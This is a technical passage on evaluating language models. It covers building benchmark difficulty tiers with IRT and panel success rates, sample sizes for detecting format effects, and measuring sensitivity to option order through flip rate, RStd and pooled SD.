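The same item can look hard in a group of weak models and easy in a group of strong ones. Item response theory (IRT) can give it the same difficulty in both groups, as long as they share enough models or items to put their results on one scale. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks. They chose IRT over average failure rates because a difficulty label should also reflect the ability of the models that failed or solved the item.

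This advantage is smaller if every model has answered every item. In the one-parameter IRT model, two items with the same number of right answers then get the same difficulty, no matter which models answered correctly. Sorting items by failure rate therefore gives the same order as sorting them by IRT difficulty, and the same tiers if the evaluator divides the items by rank. In *RIDE*, raw error rates and IRT difficulties had similar correlations with human ratings. IRT is worth the extra work when some answers are missing, when the evaluator wants to combine results from different groups of models, or when discrimination and guessing vary between items.

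Either way, the number of different models matters. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking one model the same question repeatedly may reduce noise but doesn't add another independent respondent. Sun and colleagues used 12 models on most benchmarks, with up to 32 attempts per item, or as many as 384,000 answers for a benchmark of 1,000 items. They checked the estimates by leaving out one model at a time and concluded that 12 were enough for stable results.

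If only a few models are available, their answer probabilities can help estimate difficulty. For example, Phi-3-mini's probability of 0.44 for "heat" on the radiator question is more informative than a score of zero. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding models with such probabilities improved the difficulty estimates more efficiently than adding models with only right or wrong answers. But they assumed that the probabilities were less noisy, so the gain in practice depends on whether that is true.

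Difficulties estimated from a large panel of models may still not apply to other kinds of model. When Paquin and Jain split their 1,000 models into random halves, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.99. But the models came from only 50 combinations of family and size, so the two halves contained closely related models, and their agreement is weak evidence that the difficulties would hold for a different kind of model. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which used models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, warns that larger frontier models could change the order of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found some evidence that difficulties carry over to new models. When they tested Qwen3 models, which they had not used in their estimates, accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group of items to the hardest.

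The hardest items are the most difficult to label. If every model in the panel fails two items, the results don't show which is harder, and a much stronger model may answer one of them easily. The panel should therefore include models close in ability to the strongest one under test.

### Why the tested model should not set its own tiers

Comparing formats within difficulty tiers is circular if the tiers come from a single run of the model, with the items it got right called easy and the rest hard. Chance partly determines which tier each item ends up in, and that luck will not carry over to the next run.

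Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and a model has a 95% chance of answering each item in one half correctly and a 55% chance for each item in the other half. On average, it gets 475 of the first half and 275 of the second half right, so the "easy" tier, made up of the items it got right, has 750 items and the "hard" tier has 250. The evaluator then runs the same test again under the same conditions.

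| Tier from the first run | Items | First accuracy | Expected second accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 750 | 100% | 80.3% |
| Hard | 250 | 0% | 59.0% |
| All items | 1,000 | 75% | 75% |

If the second run had used a different format that had no effect, the evaluator might still report that the format lowered scores by 20 points on easy items and raised them by 59 on hard ones. This is regression to the mean, because the model tends to do worse the second time on items it got right by luck and better on items it got wrong by bad luck. The tiers are also badly mixed, since more than a third of the "easy" items come from the harder half.

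Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always give its most probable answer. It may then repeat its answer to an identical prompt, but reordering the options can still change the answer when the choice is close. Averaging many runs makes the difficulty labels less noisy, but if every run uses the same format, the labels will still reflect that format's quirks. At the least, the runs that set the tiers should be separate from the runs that measure the format effect.

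### Taking the labels from the other models

A cleaner solution is to leave the tested model out of its own labels. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, did this in an audit of how models respond to misleading hints. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. For each item and each tested model, they calculated

d = (other models that answered correctly) / (number of other models),

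using only answers to a neutral prompt with no hint. Items with d above 0.75 were easy for the tested model, items below 0.25 were hard, and the rest were medium. The tested model's own lucky and unlucky answers can't affect its tiers.

With four models, though, d can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. An item is easy if all three other models get it right, hard if all three get it wrong, and medium otherwise, so moving the upper cut from 0.75 to 0.9 would not change any item's tier. Chance also has a large effect on the tiers. If each of the three models independently has a 70% chance of getting an item right, the item has a 34% chance of being rated easy, 63% medium and 3% hard. Ravikiran and Vohra call the score coarse, but support its use by showing that pairs of models tend to get the same items right, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.52.

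The method can also put the same question in different tiers for different models. If GPT-5.4 is the only one of the four models to fail a question, the question counts as easy for GPT-5.4, because the other three got it right. For each of those three it counts as medium, because one of its three peers failed. Two models' hard tiers can therefore contain different questions, which makes results on those tiers harder to compare. An evaluator who wants to rank models by format sensitivity would do better with a separate panel that contains none of the tested models. Every model then gets the same tiers, and a panel of 12 models gives 13 possible success rates instead of four.

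### Which format the labels should come from

Leaving out the tested model doesn't remove the influence of the format. If a silly distractor makes an item easy with lettered options, it probably does so for the whole panel. Suppose the panel has these success rates on two items, and the tested model behaves in the same way:

| Item | Lettered options | Free response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
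| 2 | 50% | 90% | 70% |

If the labels come from lettered options, item 1 is easy and item 2 is hard, so switching to free response appears to lower scores by 40 points on easy items and raise them by 40 on hard ones. If the labels come from free response, the conclusion reverses. Averaging the two formats puts both items in the same tier, where the net effect is correctly zero for this pair.

So the difficulty labels should come either from the average of the formats being compared or from a format outside the comparison. Averaging treats the formats equally but requires running the panel in all of them. A study of option order would average over all the rotations. A separate format may need fewer runs, but it should not share quirks with just one of the formats being compared. For example, scored completions could reasonably supply the labels when comparing two ways of lettering the options.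 Neither method shows whether an item is hard because of its content or its format, which needs a separate check.

Downloaded results need the same care. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from HELM and from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found systematic shifts in measured ability between the two evaluation procedures. Kordi and colleagues, Paquin and Jain, and Ding and colleagues based their difficulty estimates on model results from the same leaderboard, which uses the letter probability method for BBH. Estimating difficulties from those results takes almost no compute, but the estimates are poorly suited to comparing lettered options with free response, because items that are easy with letters will already be rated as easier.

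## Building the difficulty tiers

Once every item in the pool has a difficulty, the evaluator has to decide which items to keep and how to divide them into tiers. The mix of items in the test doesn't have to match the questions the model will face in use, because the evaluator can measure the format effect separately in each tier and then weight the tiers by how common such questions are in practice. In the earlier example, the same three tier effects gave 1.65 points for one mix and 5.33 for another. A test that copied a mostly easy mix might contain too few hard items to measure the format effect on them.

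### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Sun and colleagues treat a benchmark as a set of points on a difficulty scale that runs from 0, its easiest item, to 1, its hardest. A model's performance curve gives its expected score at each difficulty, and its benchmark score is the average of that curve over the benchmark's items. Two benchmarks can therefore rank the same two models differently just because the benchmarks' items are spread differently along the scale.

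To measure this, they compare the benchmark with a target distribution, which is the mix of difficulties the evaluator wants. The mismatch is the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match the target, a quantity known as the 1-Wasserstein distance. If the target is an even spread, the evaluator sorts the n items by difficulty and compares each difficulty zᵢ with an evenly spaced position uᵢ:

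mismatch = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ − uᵢ|, where uᵢ = (i − ½)/n.

Here is the calculation for a benchmark with five items:

| Item | Difficulty | Evenly spaced position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | | | 0.22 |

Their other measure, the maximum gap, is the longest stretch of the scale that contains no items. In this example it is 0.7, between items 4 and 5.

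Both measures are sensitive to extreme items, because the easiest and hardest items set the ends of the scale. Without item 5, the other four would move to 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The mismatch would fall to 0.08 and the maximum gap to 0.33. An item with a wrong answer key could have the same effect as item 5, so it is worth checking the few hardest items before acting on either number.

### What the theorems guarantee

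Suppose the difference between two models' performance curves never changes faster than L per unit of difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove that

|difference on the benchmark − difference under the target| ≤ L × mismatch.

If L is 0.5 and the mismatch is 0.178, the difference between the models' scores on the benchmark can be at most 8.9 points away from the difference under the target mix. A model that leads by more than 8.9 points on either one must therefore also lead on the other. Smaller leads might reverse. In practice L is unknown until someone has measured both models at several difficulties, so the limit is only a rough guide.

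The two curves can also come from one model tested in two answer formats. Suppose the format effect rises steadily from 0 points on the easiest items to 10 on the hardest. If difficulty is spread evenly, the average effect is 5 points, and L is 10 points. On a benchmark with a mismatch of 0.178, the average effect would then be between 3.2 and 6.8 points, before random error.

The maximum gap matters when a change affects only a narrow range of difficulty. If the range is no wider than the maximum gap, it may contain no items. Sun and colleagues prove that in the worst case no statistical test can then detect the change better than chance, however often the evaluator repeats the questions. A range wider than the gap must contain at least one item, so the evaluator can detect the change by repeating the questions enough times.

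The test in the proof can require many repetitions because it looks for a large change on any single item. On a 100-item benchmark at the 5% level, the evaluator would have to ask every item more than 1,520 times before a 10-point change reached the test's threshold. The theorem also assumes that performance depends only on difficulty, so that one item can stand for all others at the same level. Real items at the same level may differ in other ways, so a tier needs many items even if there are no gaps.

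When an evaluator has no particular use in mind, Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread of difficulty. They prove that no other target is certain to preserve the average difference between two models, wherever on the difficulty scale that difference lies. But their average gives equal weight to every part of the scale, so the result depends on the choice of scale. Items spaced evenly in log-odds are not spaced evenly in success rates. An even spread is a reasonable default, but an evaluator who knows how the model will be used should choose a target that suits that use.

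### What existing benchmarks look like

Sun and colleagues applied both measures to 25 benchmarks in seven domains. Most of the difficulty estimates came from 12 models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. For the four benchmarks that test agents on longer tasks, the researchers used existing results from between 15 and 66 models.

Ten benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10 from an even spread, and eight had a maximum gap of at least 0.10. Only HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had both.

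| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 1,273 | 0.157 | 0.042 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| BBH, ordering five objects (logic) | 250 | 0.099 | 0.128 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |

Large benchmarks tend to have items everywhere on the scale but too many in one part of it, while small ones have gaps. Size doesn't explain all of the gaps, since the typical benchmark's largest gap was 3.85 times what a random, even sample of the same size would have. The counts of ten and eight are less certain than the general pattern, because several benchmarks could fall on either side of the 0.10 thresholds. The uncertainty was typically about 0.011 for a mismatch and 0.017 to 0.041 for a maximum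 gap.

### Selecting items and filling gaps

If the pool is large enough, the evaluator can match a target distribution more closely by leaving items out. To choose k items, Sun and colleagues divide the target distribution into k equally likely slices, take the middle of each slice, and pick the unused item closest to it. They tested this on eight mathematics benchmarks, with an even spread as the target. The average mismatch fell from 0.096 to 0.028, and the rank correlation between each benchmark's model ranking and the ranking from the other seven rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Random subsets of the same size raised the correlation only to 0.895. However, about 60% of the total gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three of the eight did not improve.

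Selection can't help where the pool has no items. For these gaps, Sun and colleagues developed BenchFill, which uses a language model to rewrite existing items until one lands near the middle of the gap:

1. Take the four items closest to the target difficulty.
2. Ask a language model to write four new versions of each, showing it up to 16 nearby items with their difficulties.
3. Have a second model check that each new item's answer is correct, and discard those that fail.
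4. Run the original 12 models on the remaining items and estimate each item's difficulty, keeping the models' abilities fixed so that old and new items share a scale.
5. Add the new items to the pool and repeat, for up to eight rounds, until one is within 0.01 of the target.

At least three human experts then check the chosen item before it joins the benchmark.

On eight benchmarks, adding three items this way cut the combined length of the three largest gaps by 32.67% on average. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen items without the repeated search cut it by 17.52%. Even perfectly placed items would have cut it by only 35.06%, because a new item can at best halve a gap, and other gaps then rank among the three largest.

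The chosen items were on average just 0.005 from their targets, but a fresh set of answers would probably place them a little further away. BenchFill picks the candidate whose estimated difficulty is closest to the target, so part of that closeness will be luck. The search also takes a lot of computation. Eight rounds produce up to 128 candidates, and if the 12 models answer each one 32 times, as they did for the original AIME questions, a single new item could take about 49,000 answers. For a tiered test, which needs hundreds of items per tier, finding another pool of questions is usually more practical. BenchFill is better suited to small benchmarks with a few obvious gaps.

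### Where to cut

The simplest way to form three tiers is to sort the items by difficulty and divide them into equal thirds. On an easy benchmark, though, this can produce three easy tiers. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) ran seven strong open models on ARC and called an item easy if all seven answered it correctly with a confidence above 0.8. By this rule, 64% of ARC was easy, as was 55% of its supposedly harder subset, ARC-Challenge. The easy items in ARC could fill the bottom third and more than nine-tenths of the middle third.

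Cutting at fixed success rates avoids this. For four-option questions, an evaluator might use the panel's average success rate over all option orders as follows:

| Panel success rate | Use |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | Easy tier |
| 65% to 85% | Medium tier |
| 35% to 60% | Hard tier |
| Below 35% | Separate group, for checking answer keys and measuring flip rates |

The hard tier stops at 35% because guessing alone gives 25%, and a format effect on accuracy has little room to show near that level. The tiers have gaps between them because the labels are noisy. Suppose each of 12 panel models has a 70% chance of getting an item right. With a single cut at 75%, the item would land on the wrong side 49% of the time, whenever at least nine models got it right. Leaving out borderline items shrinks the pool but keeps the tiers more distinct.

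The evaluator should fix the cuts before looking at any format results and use the same cuts for every tested model. The panel matters as much as the cuts. Gupta and colleagues' full procedure removed 43% of MMLU with all seven models but about 50% with random groups of four, because four models all agree more often than seven do.

### How many items each tier needs

Asking the same items in both formats is much more efficient than using separate items for each, because differences in difficulty between items then cancel out. What matters is how many items change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when the format changes. Let d be the share of items that change in either direction and e the format effect, which is the difference between the two directions. The number of items needed is approximately

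n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − e²))² / e².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

For a hard tier with an expected effect of 10 points (e = 0.10) and 35% of items changing (d = 0.35), the numerator of the formula is (1.96 × 0.592 + 0.84 × 0.583)², or about 2.72. Dividing by e², which is 0.01, gives about 270 items.

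| Format effect | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Total changing | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 22.5% | 12.5% | 35% | about 270 |
| 5 points | 20% | 15% | 35% | about 1,100 |
| 5 points | 10% | 5% | 15% | about 470 |
| 1 point | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2% | about 1,570 |

With separate samples, detecting a drop from 60% to 50% would take almost 390 items in each format, or nearly 780 in total.

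The easy tier needs the most items if the aim is to detect a 1-point effect there, but that often isn't worth the effort. If only an effect of 3 points or more would matter, and 4% of items switch between correct and incorrect when the format changes, about 350 items are enough.

Comparing the effects in two tiers takes more items than measuring either effect alone. With 270 hard items and 1,570 easy ones, the chance of detecting the 9-point difference between the effects is only about 71%. Raising it to 80% takes about 335 hard items. Adding easy items would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the hard tier.

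A pilot run can supply d, but d also includes changes unrelated to format. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested whether models could tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 30 languages, using 100 deliberately difficult sentences per language. They ran each model three times at its default settings, and its best and worst accuracy in a language typically differed by 22 points, about twice what they expected from sampling noise. Such instability raises d without raising e, so the evaluator needs more items or several runs of each item.

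The formula also assumes that items are independent. Two nearly identical questions carry less information than two different ones, so the evaluator should remove close duplicates before counting items. Gupta and colleagues flagged 12.6% of ARC and 3.3% of MMLU as too similar to other items.

### Balancing the tiers

A format effect that grows from the easy tier to the hard one may have nothing to do with difficulty if the tiers also differ in subject. Gupta and colleagues' filter changed the mix of subjects in MMLU substantially. It removed 73% of the questions on high school government and politics but only 4% of those on abstract algebra. They also dropped all 895 questions on moral scenarios because these differed so much in form from the rest. Professional law rose from 10.9% of the questions to 16.8%. If models are unusually sensitive to format on legal questions, the filtered set will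 show a larger format effect even if difficulty makes no difference.

The evaluator can prevent this by having each subject contribute the same number of items to every tier. If a subject has 40 easy, 60 medium and 25 hard items, it contributes 25 to each tier. This is feasible for MMLU, where subject explains little of the variation in difficulty, so most subjects should contain items at several levels. The evaluator has to leave a subject with no easy items out of the comparison, but can still report its results separately.

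Length needs similar treatment, since harder questions may simply be longer. Burkert and colleagues balanced length between their correct and incorrect sentences by making small adjustments to the final selection, which gave medians of 39 and 35 characters. In some languages length still predicted the right answer fairly well, so they tested whether models scored better on sentences where it did, and found no consistent advantage. Researchers building tiers can likewise match typical lengths first, then check whether the format effect differs between short and long items within a tier.

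Correct answers should be spread evenly over the letters in every tier. If 40% of the correct answers in the hard tier are at A, a model that picks A whenever it can't solve an item will get 40% of those items right instead of 25%. Running each item in all rotations of its options removes this imbalance. The number of options should also be the same in every tier because it affects both the guessing rate and the flip cap.

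### Wrong answer keys in the hard tier

A wrong answer key makes a question look harder than it is, so mislabelled items tend to end up in the hard tier. Suppose a pool of 1,000 items has 20 wrong keys and the evaluator puts the 100 hardest items in the hard tier. If all 20 mislabelled items are among them, the error rate is 20% in that tier, compared with 2% in the pool.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may raise the share of errors in this way. It removes easy items only when all seven models agree with the key, so most items with wrong keys are likely to stay. If all of them stayed, the share of wrong keys would rise by a factor of 1.75 on MMLU and 3.2 on ARC.

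Errors in the answer key can make a model look less sensitive to format than it is. If the model confidently gives the true answer in both formats, a miskeyed item is marked wrong both times and shows no change. If such items make up 20% of the hard tier, a 10-point effect on the valid items becomes 8 points overall, and the number of items needed to detect it rises from about 270 to 340.

It is difficult to find wrong answer keys automatically. Gupta and colleagues flagged MMLU questions that all of their top models got wrong with high confidence, about 1.4% of the benchmark. When they read the flagged questions, they found that nearly half had correct keys. They abandoned the method because it required human checking, but for a hard tier the checking seems well worth doing. There are only about 200 flagged questions, and deleting them all without reading them would remove many of the hardest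 valid ones.

M-GATE used a more thorough check. Three linguists wrote sentences for each language and were paid only for those that fooled enough models, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones. The two who had not written a sentence therefore reviewed it without knowing which models it had fooled, and a single objection excluded it. About 17% of the candidates failed this review.

Low discrimination is another warning sign of a wrong key. But an item can also discriminate poorly because the answer depends more on which option letter a model tends to pick than on its ability. Removing every item with low discrimination could remove the format effect that the evaluator wants to measure, so it is safer to check the key and keep the item if the key is correct.

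### Items chosen to defeat particular models

Choosing items that certain models fail makes a test hard for those models, but not necessarily for others. A sentence qualified for M-GATE only if at least two of five panel models misjudged it, and Burkert and colleagues then selected mainly the sentences that the most models had misjudged. They scored models by the Matthews correlation between their judgements and the truth, which is 1 if every judgement is right, 0 at chance level and −1 if every judgement is wrong.

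The best of the 53 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, both scored 0.36, and the median model scored −0.02. On sentences that linguists had checked but not selected for difficulty, models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 on these, and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.90, up from 0.18. The low scores therefore result mostly from how the items were selected, and they are weak evidence of how well the models handle ordinary errors.

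Qwen 3-235B had the lowest score, −0.34, which is worse than guessing. It was not on the panel but presumably makes many of the same mistakes as the models that were. Burkert and colleagues also rescored each panel model's family using only sentences that had qualified without that family. Meta's models gained 0.11, and those from DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07. The xAI result included newer Grok models that had never been on the panel. Google's models gained only 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01, though both companies also had a model on the panel.

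An evaluator studying formats should therefore select items without using the tested models or their close relatives. Choosing items that models fail in one format also brings back regression to the mean, so scores will rise in any other format. A set of typical items, chosen without regard to model failures, gives a useful comparison.

Gupta and colleagues' filter is less aggressive because it removes items that every panel model gets right, rather than selecting items they get wrong. It also removes near-duplicates and items that all the models can answer without seeing the question. On ARC, filtering lowered Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 93.9% to 83.0%, which would raise its flip cap on four-option items from about 24% to 68% if its accuracy were the same in every order. The ranking of 29 models barely changed. For a tiered test, however, the evaluator should keep the easy items that the filter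 removes and use them as the easy tier. Gupta and colleagues retain a random 10% of them, partly so that evaluators can notice if future models can no longer answer them.

### Fixed tiers or adaptive selection

Instead of giving every model the same items, an evaluator can choose each item according to how the model has done so far. Hofmann and colleagues call their version Fluid Benchmarking. After each answer they update the model's estimated ability, then ask the item with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would sharpen the estimate:

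I = a² × P × (1 − P),

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is largest when P is 50%. For an item with a = 1 it is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.02 at 98%, so one well-matched item is worth about 13 easy ones. A right answer leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks, using saved versions of six models from different stages of training. They measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same ability. With 10 items per benchmark, the average distance was 20.0 places for accuracy on random items and 10.1 for Fluid Benchmarking. With 500 items, the distances were 9.1 and 8.3. Because the method favours items with high discrimination, it also avoids most items with wrong answer keys. The sets of 100 MMLU questions it selected contained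 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random sets.

These are strong results for measuring ability efficiently, but fixed tiers are better suited to measuring format effects. If a model does worse in one format, adaptive selection gives it easier items there, so the two runs no longer contain the same questions and lose the efficiency of pairing. Adaptive selection also concentrates on items that the model has about a 50% chance of answering correctly, which leaves few easy items to compare with the hard ones. Selecting for high discrimination could also exclude some of the items most sensitive to format.

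An evaluator with a small budget can use adaptive selection in a study of formats by choosing the items in a separate pilot run and then asking the same items in every format. This works only while the difficulty estimates are up to date. A model stronger than every model in the panel will quickly reach the items that none of them solved, and because these items all have the same maximum difficulty estimate, there is no basis for choosing which to ask next. Fixed tiers have the same weakness, so both methods need new difficulty estimates as models improve.

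## Measuring sensitivity to option order and option letters

Once the tiers are ready, the evaluator asks every item in several option orders and compares the answers. Rotating the options, as in the radiator example, puts every option at every letter using the fewest orders.

### The rotation protocol

1. Ask each item in all K rotations, where K is the number of options. Each rotation moves every option one place down the list and the last option to the top. The question, the instructions and any worked examples stay the same.
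2. Translate each letter the model gives into the option that stood at that letter.
3. Calculate the accuracy over all the answers, the flip rate, and the letter distribution, which is the share of answers at each letter.

Here are the results for a test of four items. Options are numbered by their original order, and option 1 is always correct.

| Item | Letters chosen in the four rotations | Options chosen | Right answers | Flips? |
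|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | No |
| 2 | C, D, A, B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | No |
| 3 | A, A, A, A | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | A, B, A, A | 1, 1, 3, 2 | 2 | Yes |

The model is right 7 times out of 16, an accuracy of 43.8%. Two of the four items flip, a flip rate of 50%. The model chooses A nine times, B three times, and C and D twice each. A model unaffected by option order would choose each letter exactly four times, regardless of its accuracy.

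The evaluator also needs a rule for replies that contain no readable answer. Ok and colleagues keep an item only if the model answered it in every rotation. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, keep any item with at least one readable answer. Their rule drops fewer items but can understate the flip rate, because an item with only one readable answer can't flip. Whichever rule the evaluator picks, they should report the number of unreadable answers.

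### Rotations, all orders or a single shuffle

Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and ten options in more than 3.6 million. Running the four rotations of the options on MMLU's 14,042 test items takes 56,168 prompts, and running all 24 orders takes 337,008.

Ok and colleagues ran all 24 orders with eight models on four benchmarks. The average flip rate was 37.7% over the rotations and 47.2% over all 24 orders. The combinations of model and benchmark ranked almost the same on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.997, so rotations are good enough for comparing models or tiers. Rotations miss some changes partly because they keep the options in the same sequence, so "light" always comes straight after "heat" unless "heat" is last.

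A single random shuffle needs only two prompts per item, including the original order, but it misses more sensitivity. Suppose a model always answers A. A random shuffle of four options leaves the same option at A a quarter of the time, so about a quarter of the items appear stable. Rotating the options by one place moves every option, so it would catch all of these items. Rotation is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who can run only two orders. Two orders still can't put each of four options at every letter, so the distribution of chosen letters will partly reflect where the options were placed.

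### Recall by letter

The oldest of the common measures of selection bias compares accuracy across the letters of the correct answers. The recall for a letter is the model's accuracy on items whose correct answer is at that letter. Zheng and colleagues introduced RStd, the standard deviation of these recalls:

RStd = √[(1/K) × Σ (Rⱼ − R̄)²],

where Rⱼ is the recall for letter j and R̄ is the average recall. They preferred it to counting the model's answers because a benchmark's correct answers may be unevenly placed. If 40% of them are at A, a perfect model answers A 40% of the time without any bias, but its recall is 100% for every letter.

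In their earlier example of moving every correct answer on MMLU to one letter, the recalls were:

| Model | A | B | C | D | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 9.7 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% | 4.8 points |

Each recall in this table comes from the same questions. But Zheng and colleagues normally calculated RStd from a single option order, in which each letter is the correct answer to a different set of questions. If the questions with correct answers at D are harder, recall will be lower at D even for a model with no preference between letters.

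Hanna and Feng took 20 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. In one test, they showed each model a single option at a time, asked for a score from 0 to 100, and counted the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. The models saw no letters or order, so they couldn't have preferred any letter or position, yet RStd for the benchmark's original order ranged from 2.3 to 3.6 points across four models.

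Much of the problem came from relational options, such as "all of the above", which refer to other options and are hard to judge on their own. A relational option was the correct answer to 41 questions, and it was at D in 37 of them. GPT-4.1 mini scored 77.4% on questions with the correct answer at D, compared with 83.5% to 86.6% at the other letters. Without those 41 questions, its score at D rose to 82.6%.

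Calculating RStd over all the rotations solves this, because every question then counts once at every letter. But rotation causes another problem for relational options. "All of the above" makes no sense at the top of the list, so a model that changes its answer there may be responding to the change in meaning. In Hanna and Feng's sample, 78 of the 1,140 questions had a relational option, as either a correct or an incorrect answer, which could add up to 6.8 percentage points to a flip rate. The evaluator should reword these options, for example as "all of the other options", and update the letters in options such as "both A and B". It also helps to check whether the results change when these questions are left out.

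### Separating how often answers change from where they land

Another measure of selection bias is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, which Ok and colleagues call the pooled selection-rate SD, or pooled SD. In October 2026 they showed that the pooled SD exactly equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew, which is how unevenly the answers to the flipping items are spread across the letters.

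The result follows from how rotations work. If the model picks the same option every time, that option visits each letter once, so the item adds one answer to every letter. Items that don't flip therefore have a perfectly even letter distribution, with a share of 1/K at each letter. Let F be the flip rate and g(r) the share of the flipping items' answers at letter r. The share of all answers at that letter is then

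f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r).

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K).

Every letter's deviation from an even share is F times its deviation among the flipping items, so the same is true of the standard deviations:

pooled SD = flip rate × positional skew.

In the four-item test above, A received 56.25% of all answers, 31.25 percentage points above an even share. On the two items that flipped, it received 87.5%, or 62.5 points above. The overall excess is half as large because only half the items flipped.

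Two models can have the same pooled SD and behave quite differently. Suppose they each answer 1,000 four-option items:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Items that flip | 400 | 100 |
| Flipping items' answers at A, B, C, D | 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% | 45%, 25%, 25%, 5% |
| Positional skew | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| All answers at A, B, C, D | 27%, 25%, 25%, 23% | 27%, 25%, 25%, 23% |
| Pooled SD | 0.014 | 0.014 |

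Models X and Y have identical overall letter distributions, but reordering the options changes Model X's answer on four times as many items as Model Y's. When the answer does change, Model Y has a much stronger preference for A over D than Model X does.

Ok and colleagues measured the effects of option order and option letters in all 41 of their open models, which come from seven families and have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Two of the 12 benchmarks had two options per question, nine had four and one had ten. Not every model was tested on every benchmark, which left 446 combinations of model and benchmark. The main results use the letter probability method, and they checked these results with worked examples in the prompt and with written answers.

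In 30% of comparisons between a base model and its further-trained release, the pooled SD and the flip rate moved in opposite directions. Counting only pairs where both changes were clearly larger than sampling error lowered the figure to 16%. The further-trained models usually flipped on fewer items, but their remaining flips sometimes leaned so strongly towards certain letters that the pooled SD rose. An evaluator who looked only at the pooled SD would conclude that training had made those models more sensitive to order.

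The skew is hard to estimate when few items flip, as is common in an easy tier. If ten items flip and every answer to them is random, the skew will typically be about 0.07 by chance. If 400 flip, it will be about 0.01. A higher skew in the easy tier than in the hard one may therefore be mostly noise.

RStd also splits into two factors when the evaluator calculates it over all the rotations. An item that doesn't flip is right at every letter or wrong at every letter, so it can't make one letter's recall differ from another's. RStd is therefore the flip rate times the standard deviation, across letters, of the model's accuracy on the flipping items. Dividing RStd by the flip rate gives that second factor. For Hanna and Feng's MMLU results, it is approximately as follows:

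| Model | Flip rate | RStd | RStd divided by flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3% | 2.0 points | 10 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 0.4 points | 2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 2.3 points | 7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 5.6 points | 10 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 53.3% | 0.8 points | 2 points |

Llama-3.1-8B's RStd is nearly three times GPT-4.1 mini's because more of its answers change when the options are reordered. On the items where answers change, the two models' accuracy is about equally uneven. When Llama reasoned before answering, its RStd fell by 85%, but more than half of its answers still depended on option order.

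RStd can also miss flips between wrong options. If a model never picks the correct option on a group of items but switches between two distractors as the order changes, those flips don't affect RStd.

### Repeat disagreement

Some answer changes are not caused by option order. Hanna and Feng set the temperature to 0, but their models were hosted by outside companies and may still answer the same prompt differently. They acknowledge that this may have caused some of their flips. Repeat disagreement is how often a model's answer changes when the evaluator resends the same prompt.

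Ok and colleagues tested three closed models on 535 MMLU questions. They asked each question with its answer options in all four rotations, then repeated every question in the original order.

| Model | Same order asked twice | Two different orders | Difference | Flip rate over four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | −0.1 points | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 0.5 points | 11.6% |
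| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 4.2 points | 34.2% |

Reordering the options changed the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra about as often as repeating the prompt unchanged. The difference between the two rates was clearly larger than sampling error only for GPT-6 Luna.

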